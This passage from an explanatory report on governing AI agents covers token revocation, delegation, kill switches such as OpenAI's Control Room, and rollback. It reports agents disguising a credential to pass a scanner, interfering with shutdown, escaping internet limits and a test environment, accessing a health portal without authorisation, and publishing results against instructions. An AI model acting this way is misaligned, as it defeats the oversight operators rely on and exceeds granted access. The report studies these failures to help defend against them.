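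The provider can also tell services that it has revoked a token, either by publishing a list or by sending a signal. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID protocol for reporting security events in nearly real time. If the signal takes five seconds to reach the supplier, the agent loses access there at 10:03:05. If the supplier instead downloads a list every five minutes, the agent may keep access for almost five minutes more. A service that misses the signal will accept the token until it expires. Short expiry times also keep revocation lists short, because services can delete a revoked token once it expires.

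With a live check, the supplier asks the provider about every request, so the agent's next request after 10:03 fails. However, each request has to wait for an answer. Most of the wait would probably come from the network, since the decision itself can be very fast. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports decisions in under ten microseconds from the core of a prototype policy engine. A service can save time by reusing a stored answer, but a revoked agent then keeps its access until that answer expires. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses stored approvals to reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

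The table compares the methods for 1,000 agents that each make one request a second and use tokens that expire after ten minutes. The numbers are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

| Method | Delay after a revocation at 10:03 | Load on the provider | If the provider goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 7 minutes (10 at most) | 100 renewals a minute | Agents work until their tokens expire, then stop |
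| Expiry and a signal | Seconds, if the signal arrives | 100 renewals a minute, plus a message to each service for every revocation | Agents work until their tokens expire, and new revocations do not reach services |
| Live check | None, unless the service reuses old answers | 60,000 checks a minute, plus renewals | Depends on whether services fail closed |

A service *fails closed* if it refuses all requests when the system that authorises them is unavailable. If services use live checks and fail closed, an outage at the provider would stop all 1,000 agents at once, including those doing urgent work. If services instead let requests through unchecked, the work continues, but anyone who can take the provider offline can also prevent revocation. Expiry is a compromise, since agents can keep working for up to ten minutes after an outage begins and then stop.

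A firm can use different methods for different actions. It might rely on expiry when an agent reads the stock database, because a few extra minutes of access do little harm, and require a live check before the agent places an order.

South argues that expiry times are poorly suited to fast agents and suggests also limiting the number of operations. A token good for three requests allows at most three more, however long revocation takes. But someone has to count the requests, which is harder if several services accept the same token. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of each request, so a single one could still order 400 monitors.

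### Authority in a chain of sub-agents

The purchasing agent delegates part of its task to the sub-agent on the supplier's website. The sub-agent should receive only what it needs, and never more than the purchasing agent has. Security engineers call this narrowing *attenuation*. In Tallam's model, an agent's authority is whatever every link above it permits:

*A*ₙ(*t*) = *C*₁(*t*) ∩ *C*₂(*t*) ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ(*t*)

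Here *C*ᵢ(*t*) is the set of permissions granted at link *i* that have not expired at time *t*, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common. Suppose the firm lets the purchasing agent read the stock database and order up to 50 monitors until 10:10. The purchasing agent lets the sub-agent order up to 40 until 10:05. Until then, the sub-agent can order up to 40 monitors but can't read the database. If the purchasing agent mistakenly writes 400 into the sub-agent's grant, the firm's limit of 50 still applies.

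There are two main ways to produce the narrower token. In *token exchange*, the purchasing agent sends its own token to the identity provider and requests a more limited one for the sub-agent. The provider can check the new limits against the old ones and record which token the new one came from. Every delegation requires an extra request to the provider.

The purchasing agent can also narrow a token without contacting anyone, if the token is in a suitable format such as a *macaroon*. The service that issues a macaroon keeps a secret key *K* and uses it to calculate a fingerprint of the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, such as "at most 40 monitors", and replace the fingerprint with a new one:

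*s*₀ = MAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = MAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

MAC is a function that produces a fingerprint from a key and a text, *id* is the identifier, *c*ᵢ is the restriction added at step *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the resulting fingerprint. The purchasing agent gives the sub-agent the restrictions and only the latest fingerprint. The sub-agent can add restrictions, but to remove one it would need an earlier fingerprint, which it can't work out from the latest one. The service repeats the calculation from *K* and checks that the result matches the fingerprint it received.

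When the firm revokes the purchasing agent's grant, every token derived from it should stop working. Otherwise the sub-agent could keep ordering monitors after its parent has lost the right to do so. Token exchange makes this fairly simple, because the provider knows which tokens it derived from the grant and can revoke them all. When agents narrow tokens themselves, the issuer may not know that the sub-agent exists. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved. A service could reject every token that carries the original token's identifier, but someone must first tell it that the original has been revoked.

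The firm can limit this risk by ensuring that no sub-agent's token outlasts its parent's. In the example, the sub-agent would then lose access by 10:05 even if the revocation at 10:03 never reached the supplier. The supplier also needs to be able to read the whole chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard way to represent and validate such chains.

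Revocation can itself cause damage if it interrupts a task, for example when a sub-agent has placed an order but not yet recorded it in the stock database. In the presentation *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, describes customers who improvise under pressure and do more harm than the attacker. He recommends working out beforehand which business functions depend on each credential and who may decide to revoke it.

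### Credentials that revocation misses

An issuer can revoke only the credentials it knows about. According to Saul, AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in incident responders' inventories, so responders can't tell what a compromised credential gives access to or how to revoke it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that is not in it. This blocks unknown credentials, but only at services that check the registry.

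Revoking an agent's token at the firm's identity provider does not cancel credentials issued by other organisations. Suppose the supplier gave the firm an API key, and the purchasing agent copied it to an outside note-taking service. The firm has to ask the supplier to cancel the key, which disables every copy. If someone has used the key to create a second one, the supplier must find and cancel that as well. NIST also warns that agents may come across orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain further access. After an incident, the firm may therefore have to cancel more credentials than it meant to give the agent.

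An agent that remains registered may be able to obtain new tokens after its old ones are revoked. South distinguishes revocation from *de-provisioning*, which permanently removes an agent's identity and all the rights attached to it. A company could de-provision an agent with SCIM, a protocol for creating and deleting accounts across many services, much as it closes the accounts of an employee who leaves.

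### Permitted actions can still be mistakes

A valid token shows that an agent is allowed to do something, but the action may still be unwise. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes them, because its permissions allow it to change files almost anywhere. A narrower scope would have prevented this, but no scope would stop the purchasing agent from ordering 40 monitors of the wrong size from the right supplier.

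The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about a case from August 2026, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The other customer would presumably have kept their place if the booking system had checked that each request concerned only the user's own bookings.

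Some harm comes from combinations of permitted actions. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to email people outside the company, but should not do one right after the other. Tallam notes that existing policy engines usually evaluate each request separately, and proposes that they also consider the agent's earlier actions in the session.

### Current practice and the May 2026 guidance

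The Australian guidance is a joint publication with cybersecurity agencies from the other Five Eyes countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. Its main recommendations on authority are to:

- give each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates;
- grant the minimum access for each task, and replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
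- check identity and authority at a central decision point on every request, and require fresh cryptographic proof before privileged ones;
- forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to delegate without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of the chain;
- require human approval for high-impact actions, with designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions these are.

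The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays $8,000 deposits without approval would probably conflict with that advice. The guidance supports its recommendations with hypothetical scenarios and does not measure how well the recommendations work. Checking every request at a central point makes that point's reliability critical. The agencies recommend safe defaults and partial operation when components fail, but leave each organisation to decide which actions may continue during an outage.

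Many deployments fall short of these recommendations. NIST describes shared logins, long-lived keys and overly broad access as familiar problems that companies are repeating in their hurry to deploy agents. Microsoft, Okta and other vendors have begun to offer systems for registering and managing agents, though South found that these systems worked together only to a limited extent.

NIST's own project is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues proposed to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, and to publish a practice guide. Their paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference abstract by co-author Galluzzo (2026). NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. The page now uses "SI" (super intelligence)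 in place of "AI".

The first phase will cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A practice guide with that scope could help the firm control what the purchasing agent does in its stock database, but would be less useful to the supplier, which has to deal with an agent that somebody else runs.

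## How is a running agent stopped, and how long does it take?

Revoking the purchasing agent's token blocks its requests to services that check the token, but the agent keeps running and may hold other credentials. To stop it altogether, someone has to notice the problem, decide to intervene, and cut off something the agent can't work without.

### Pausing an agent for review

In an oversight layer, a monitor flags an action and a person approves it, rejects it or stops the agent. The monitor can be a simple rule, such as flagging every order above 100 units, or a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. Either could hold an order for 400 computer monitors until an employee noticed the extra zero and rejected it.

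OpenAI built such a layer for a model that works unattended for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had paused internal use of the model after it worked around several restrictions. In one case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner that had blocked its use. Each step can look acceptable on its own, so the new monitor reviews the whole session. It can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

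OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI was grading its own system on failures it already knew about.

Reviewers who face too many flags, like people who face too many approval requests, may stop reading them. Suppose the purchasing vendor runs 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000. At three minutes each, the 500 daily false alarms would take 25 hours to review, or about a full working day for three people. If only five real problems are mixed in with them, a reviewer who approves every flagged action will almost always be right. The vendor could make the monitor less sensitive,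 but the monitor would then miss more real problems.

Software can also examine the flags first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers that come before the human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the layer that needs the least compute uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI accepts many false alarms from the probes and passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear, in case they missed something. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened.

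Internal Codex traffic and training runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) of the work it covered, though the figure varied substantially between workloads.

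An operator also has to decide whether the agent keeps running while a flag is under review. OpenAI's session monitor can pause the agent first and leave the user to restart it. The company's August rule for training runs and evaluations let the activity continue for up to 30 minutes, after which reviewers were expected to pause it unless they had shown conclusively that the flag was false. Pausing first is safer, but a false alarm in a large training run could leave many expensive chips idle.

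### Where a stop can act

An agent depends on its own software, a model, a network connection and accounts at other services. Someone can cut off any of these, but doing so leaves other things running.

| What someone cuts off | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The loop that passes the model's commands to tools | Sub-agents on other machines, and programs the agent started separately |
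| The model's output | New decisions and commands | The software around the model, and any script the agent has already started |
| Network access | Requests to outside services | Programs on the same machine, and jobs that outside services have already accepted |
| Accounts | Requests that need those accounts | The agent itself, with any other credentials it holds |

These controls also belong to different parties. The firm subscribes to the purchasing service, so it can close the agent's account in the stock database but can't end the agent's process. The vendor can end the process. If the vendor rents its model, the model's supplier could refuse to produce any more output, but that would cut off all the vendor's customers unless the supplier can tell them apart.

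Cutting power to the hardware stops everything on the machine, including other customers' agents. It doesn't stop a sub-agent on another machine or cancel an order that the supplier has already received.

Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in experiments, so a stop mechanism should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent should also be unable to tamper with it. One action that OpenAI's safeguards missed in the replay was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out without running. If it had worked, it could have ended a monitor running there under the same permissions.

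### The training run of September 20

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached an outside service during a training run. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

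According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The alert was reasonably fast, taking half the 30 minutes that TechSpot reports as OpenAI's target. The August rule on pausing seems to have covered the run, since it applied to all training with tools for models above a certain capability level. If reviewers had followed it, the run would have stopped about two hours earlier.

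An automatic stop that fails may delay human intervention, because a reviewer who expects the system to act could take its inaction as a sign that the run is safe. The interface should therefore show whether the system tried to stop the run and whether it succeeded, and the reviewer should have clear authority to stop the run without waiting for the system.

OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor had not given all of them the expected severity. In some, the agent did not get the information it was looking for, and the monitor classified this as a failure to get out, even though requests had reached outside services. A faster stop would not have helped in these cases, because nobody knew a stop was needed.

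OpenAI responded by adding two independent blocks, either of which should prevent that kind of access, and reviewing its response procedures. It also paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, but said it would not resume training the model involved.

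### Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research workload that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

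1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation.
2. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links the job to an approved safety case and returns a job ID.
3. When the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with the job ID to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If it is, the engine produces the output.
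5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an instruction to Control Room, which marks the job ID as stopped.
6. The job's code keeps running and can request more output, but the engine refuses.

A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Requiring one makes researchers state their assumptions before the job starts, but those assumptions can be wrong even if the safety case is approved. The safety case for the September run was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

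The engine is a better place for the check than the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) gives OpenAI's reasoning, which is that many researchers write the job code and change it often, whereas requests for model output pass through a few uniform systems. With the check in the engine, a mistake in one experiment's code can't disable the stop. The same job ID also covers every model the job uses.

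The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the system briefly caches authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. A stopped job may keep getting output until its cached authorisation expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room also fails closed, so a breakdown or an attack on it would halt OpenAI's research but could not keep a model running after an order to stop it. The Insider reported that research on the most advanced models already worked this way and that the rest would within days.

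Control Room has several limits:

- The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do.
- The job's code keeps running, and so might a script that the agent has already started, if the script doesn't need the model.
- The system covers research. OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models that it offers to customers.
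- A model that someone runs outside the system would not be subject to its checks, though OpenAI says it continually looks for such models.

Stopping an agent also can't reverse what it has already done. The long-running model, for example, published its results on a public GitHub page, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and later used the method in their own work.

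The design seems sound, but the evidence for its performance comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many interventions followed false alarms.

### Adding up the delay

The time an agent has to act after something goes wrong is the sum of three delays:

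*T* = *T*(detection) + *T*(decision) + *T*(enforcement)

If the agent takes *r* actions a second, it can take about *r* × *T* actions before it stops. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 actions in 35 seconds and 4,500 in two and a half hours.

The next table applies this rate to the September timings. The decision time includes the wait for a reviewer. The first row uses the reported times, and the other rows are hypothetical. The action counts are illustrative, since the real agent may have worked at a different speed.

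| Case | Detection | Decision | Enforcement | Total | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run as it happened | 15 min | 2 h 33 min, including the manual stop | – | 2 h 48 min | 5,040 |
| A reviewer takes the full 30 minutes, then uses Control Room | 15 min | 33 min | 35 s | 48 min 35 s | about 1,460 |
| The monitor instructs Control Room directly | 15 min | none | 35 s | 15 min 35 s | about 470 |
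| The same, with no caching delay | 15 min | none | none | 15 min | 450 |

On these numbers, removing the caching delay would prevent about 17 actions, while halving the detection time would prevent 225. Letting the monitor stop the job without waiting for a reviewer would prevent almost 1,000 if the reviewer would have taken the full 30 minutes, but every false alarm would then interrupt a job. An operator could limit automatic stops to the most serious kinds of flag and send the rest to a person.

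Detection can take far longer than 15 minutes. Mediafax describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, too late for a fast stop to make a difference.

The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the harm occurs. When OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from the attack on Hugging Face, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours later. Even a response as slow as September's would have left more than 27 hours before the breach. However, the test favoured the monitoring, because OpenAI had expanded it after the attack and knew what had happened.

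The purchasing agent can pay the $8,000 deposit in one action, so even an instant stop would come too late if the monitor raised the alarm after the payment. For actions like this, the oversight layer has to hold the request until someone approves it.

### Stop systems from other companies

The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have also developed kill switches or other controls, but gives no test results for them. "Kill switch" can describe quite different products, so a buyer needs to know where each one acts.

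| What the product controls | How it could stop the purchasing agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The computers that run the agent | End the process or disconnect the machine | Sub-agents on computers without the product |
| Accounts and logins | Disable the agent's identity | Services that use their own keys |
| Access to a model | Refuse further output | An agent that switches to another model |
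| Chips or data centres | Halt the hardware | Agents running elsewhere |

A security company would usually be in the first position, and a company that manages logins in the second. Microsoft's and Okta's systems for registering agents, for instance, are well placed to disable an agent's identity. None of these positions would help the firm much if the purchasing agent ran on the vendor's machines, because the firm could install the product only on systems it controlled.

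A vendor that advertises a stop within one second may be counting from when the user clicks a button to when the system sends the stop command, not to the agent's last action. A buyer can check this by running a harmless agent that sends a request to a test service every second, stopping it, and finding the last request in the service's log. The buyer should repeat the test with sub-agents running and with the stop system offline.

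Some engineers want a stop in the hardware as well. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that current safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that people can "pull the plug". TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that his proposals include real-time kill switches in AI clusters and equipment that monitors for abnormal behaviour. A hardware stop could still work after an agent had compromised the software above it, but it would be much less selective than a software stop.

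### Stopping halfway through a task

An abrupt stop, like a badly timed revocation, can leave a task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. If someone stops the purchasing agent after it has correctly ordered 40 monitors and paid the deposit, but before it updates the stock database, an employee or another agent may see no monitors on order and buy 40 more.

Operators can reduce this risk by offering several kinds of stop. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, has a separate command for each. UK AISI's *Control Channel* explains that *cancel* ends a running task, while *drain* lets test cases in progress finish but prevents new ones from starting. *Pause* also prevents new work from starting and can optionally hold work in progress, and *resume* continues it.

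A purchasing service could use the same distinctions. If the vendor only wants to install an update, it can drain the agent, letting it finish the current order but accept no new ones. If the agent is paying a fraudster, draining would let the payment go through, so the person in charge should be able to stop the agent immediately, without first working out how to clean up.

A safe handover depends mostly on what the operator's software recorded before the stop. It should keep a list of steps outside the agent and mark each one as planned, sent or confirmed:

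| Step | State when the agent stops | What the person taking over does |
|---|---|---|
| Order 40 monitors | Confirmed | Nothing |
| Pay the deposit | Sent | Asks the bank or the supplier whether the payment arrived |
| Update the stock database | Planned | Makes the entry |
| Email the warehouse | Planned | Sends the email once the order is certain |

The "sent" steps are the hardest to handle. If the connection fails after the payment request leaves, the software has no record of whether the bank received it, and sending it again might pay the deposit twice. Payment systems often solve this by giving each request a unique number. If the same number arrives again, the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

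The person taking over also needs access that doesn't depend on the agent's credentials. If the firm has revoked the only account that can edit the stock database, nobody can correct the entry. The firm could keep a separate account for them that can finish or cancel existing orders but not place new ones.

A stop that leaves some ordinary software running can make handover easier. After Control Room stops a job, for instance, the research code could still save its results and logs. Researchers would have to write that part of the code in advance and make it work without the model. The purchasing vendor could write a similar short program that saves the list of steps, releases any locked database records and notifies the firm.

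Restarting the agent needs as much care as stopping it. After a two-day pause, the supplier's price may have changed, or an employee may have bought the monitors elsewhere, and the agent's saved history would include neither change. Before the agent resumes, the software should recheck the unfinished steps and ask for new approval of any payment. If the agent was stopped because it made a mistake, someone also has to correct the instruction or data that caused it, or the agent may repeat the order for 400.

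## Which actions can be undone, and how does a rollback work?

Stopping the purchasing agent does not undo its four actions: an order for 400 monitors, an $8,000 deposit, a changed stock database and an email to the warehouse. A *rollback* returns affected systems to an earlier state by restoring a *checkpoint* (a saved state), running *compensating actions* (new actions that offset earlier ones, such as a refund), or both.

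A reliable rollback would also reduce the need to approve an agent's actions in advance. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it much easier to judge an action's result than the code or command that will produce it. An employee might miss an error in a database command but would probably notice an order for 400 monitors. The GoEX system, which is open source, runs the actions a language model generates. It introduced two protections, *undo* and, for actions that cannot be undone, *damage confinement*, which limits the harm the agent can do.

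### Three things called rollback

The easiest kind of rollback resets the agent's memory. A language-model agent's memory is mostly text, so software can delete everything after a chosen point. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls this text the agent's epistemic state and distinguishes it from the world state, the changes the agent has made outside itself. Resetting the memory leaves the world state as it was, so deleting the agent's record of the monitor order doesn't cancel the order.

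Restoring a system that the firm or its vendor controls, such as the stock database, requires an earlier copy and permission to write it back. Repairing effects on other people is harder because it depends on what they do. The supplier has to accept the cancellation, and the warehouse staff have to read the correction.

Research on agents has paid little attention to any of these. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds some rollback mechanism in 27, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include works that revert a fact in the agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues did not count these three groups separately but consider the last the rarest.

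The figure of 27 is also rough. When a second person labelled a sample of 236 works, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as covering rollback. Errors of that size would not close the gap between 27 and 269. For a buyer, the mixture of rollback types matters more than the exact count, because a product that advertises rollback may only be able to reset the agent's memory.

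### When an action is reversible

Zhai and colleagues define an action *a* as reversible if some other action *a*⁻¹ exactly cancels it:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec(*a*) is the change that *a* makes to the world, ∘ means the change on the right happens first, and id means no change overall. Creating a file is reversible in this sense because deleting the file undoes the change.

Their April 2026 paper sorts actions into four classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five, which overlap with the earlier four but don't match them exactly.

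| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading the supplier's catalogue |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Changing a stock entry after saving the old one |
| Compensable | R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Placing an order that has a fixed cancellation fee |
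| No separate class | R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking employees out of an account |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a confidential price list to a competitor |

"Idempotent" is a slightly misleading name for the first class. Programmers normally use it for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or several times, such as setting a price to $200. That action still changes the price, so an operator who relied on the usual meaning might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to undo.

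The two papers also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. The better classification seems to depend on why the email was harmful. If it gave the warehouse the wrong quantity, a correction may solve the problem. Disclosure of information is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. If the email gave a competitor the firm's confidential prices, a correction wouldn't help, because the competitor would still know them.

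Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever carries out the recovery already has permission to write that state back, without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An activity log may meet only the first condition. For example, it could contain the old stock figure even though the supplier has already begun packing the monitors.

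An action that appears only to read can also leak data. When an agent opens a web page, the address it requests can contain data from a file it read earlier. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read data, treats any call capable of sending data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to records of earlier benchmark runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could match to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra detections came from treating web reads as possible leaks, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of attack.

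### Why the class is hard to assign

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 49 in R1 or R2. These were draft ratings made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools. Most of his other ratings were more pessimistic.

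The same action can be recoverable in one setting and not in another. In one experiment, the researchers typed text into a plain web form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text returned in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text typed into a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Labelling "close tab" as either recoverable or unrecoverable would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

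An official undo command may also be incomplete. Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, has a documented command that reverses the latest recorded version, or commit. When Waghmare and Sufi used it after a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. Operators therefore have to test each recovery method under the conditions in which the agent will work.

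### Checkpoints

A checkpoint has to include everything that must match after a rollback. If software resets the agent's memory to 10:00 but leaves the files as they were at 10:30, the agent will work from outdated information about the files.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files at each decision the model makes. If the agent judges that it can't make further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores the context and files together, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

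The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with between 5 and 12 requirements. After each submission, a checking program told the agent which requirement it had failed first. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, with these results for GPT-5.4:

| What the software restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent simply carried on) | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with the note | 87.8% |
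| Files and note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Resetting the context but not the files was worse than having no rollback. Leaving out the note was also harmful, probably because the agent repeated mistakes it no longer remembered.

In another test, the researchers gave 50 failed attempts a second chance, each from the same state. The agent completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also depends on feedback such as error reports from a checking program to detect that the agent is stuck, and an agent in ordinary use may not have such a program.

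AgentRewind restores only the workspace's files. It could put back a spreadsheet of monitor prices, but it couldn't cancel the order or recall the email.

Checkpoints take up storage, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping related actions and saving the state at the end of each group. A firm that did this could no longer undo single actions within a group.

### Later work that a restoration can erase

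Suppose the agent changes the stock database at 10:00, and at 10:20 a clerk records a delivery of 12 keyboards. At 10:30 the firm restores the database from a 9:55 checkpoint. This removes both the false entry for 400 monitors and the clerk's entry for the keyboards.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with files. They let an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

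The same hazard occurred in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check comparing it with the checkpoint would have passed.

For the monitor order, the safer repair is to change one entry. The firm's software could set "monitors on order" from 400 back to 0 only if the entry still reads 400. If someone has since changed it, the software would leave it as it is and alert an employee. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of conditional update and found that it preserved later changes to the same row and to other rows. However, they tested edits made one after another, and two people writing at the same moment could still cause errors.

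### Compensating actions and sagas

A database *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the third change fails, the database discards the first two. This works well when the changes are all in one database and take a fraction of a second. But a purchase may involve a supplier, a bank and a warehouse over several days, and none of them would keep its records locked until the others had finished.

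In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*. It divides a long task into small transactions, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action. If steps *T*₁ to *T*ₖ succeed and the next one fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The software undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent books a flight, then books a hotel to suit the arrival time, and then can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel before the flight. Unlike a database transaction, a saga lets other people see and act on intermediate results, such as a hotel booking that is about to be cancelled.

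For the monitor order, the rollback could go as follows:

| What the agent did, latest first | What the firm does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed the warehouse | Sends a correction | Staff have read the first email and may have cleared space |
| Changed the stock database | Restores the monitor entry | Nothing, if nobody relied on the false figure |
| Ordered 400 monitors and paid $8,000 | Cancels the order and reclaims the deposit | The supplier keeps $400 and returns $7,600 |

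The last row combines two of the agent's actions. A strictly reversed sequence would reclaim the deposit before cancelling the order, and the supplier would probably refuse to return the money while the order was still active. Whoever designs the compensations has to notice such dependencies.

A full rollback may not be the cheapest repair, because the firm still needs 40 monitors. If the supplier agreed to cut the order from 400 monitors to 40, the firm might avoid the $400 charge. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists the choice between rolling back and letting the agent repair its own partial work as an open research problem.

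That paper also proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system the task touches. To abort the task, the coordinating software would look up every change made under the identifier, restore saved versions where they exist and run compensations elsewhere. The identifier would also help the software leave other agents' changes alone, so it could reverse the purchasing agent's stock entry without altering one that a delivery agent made in the same minute.

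If the user changes their mind partway through a task, the agent may only need to undo part of it. Zhai and colleagues' method scans the agent's history for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and rolls back to just before it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. The method can't avoid the consequences of actions already taken, such as sending an email, which they point out a better planner couldn't undo either.

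### Running the compensations automatically

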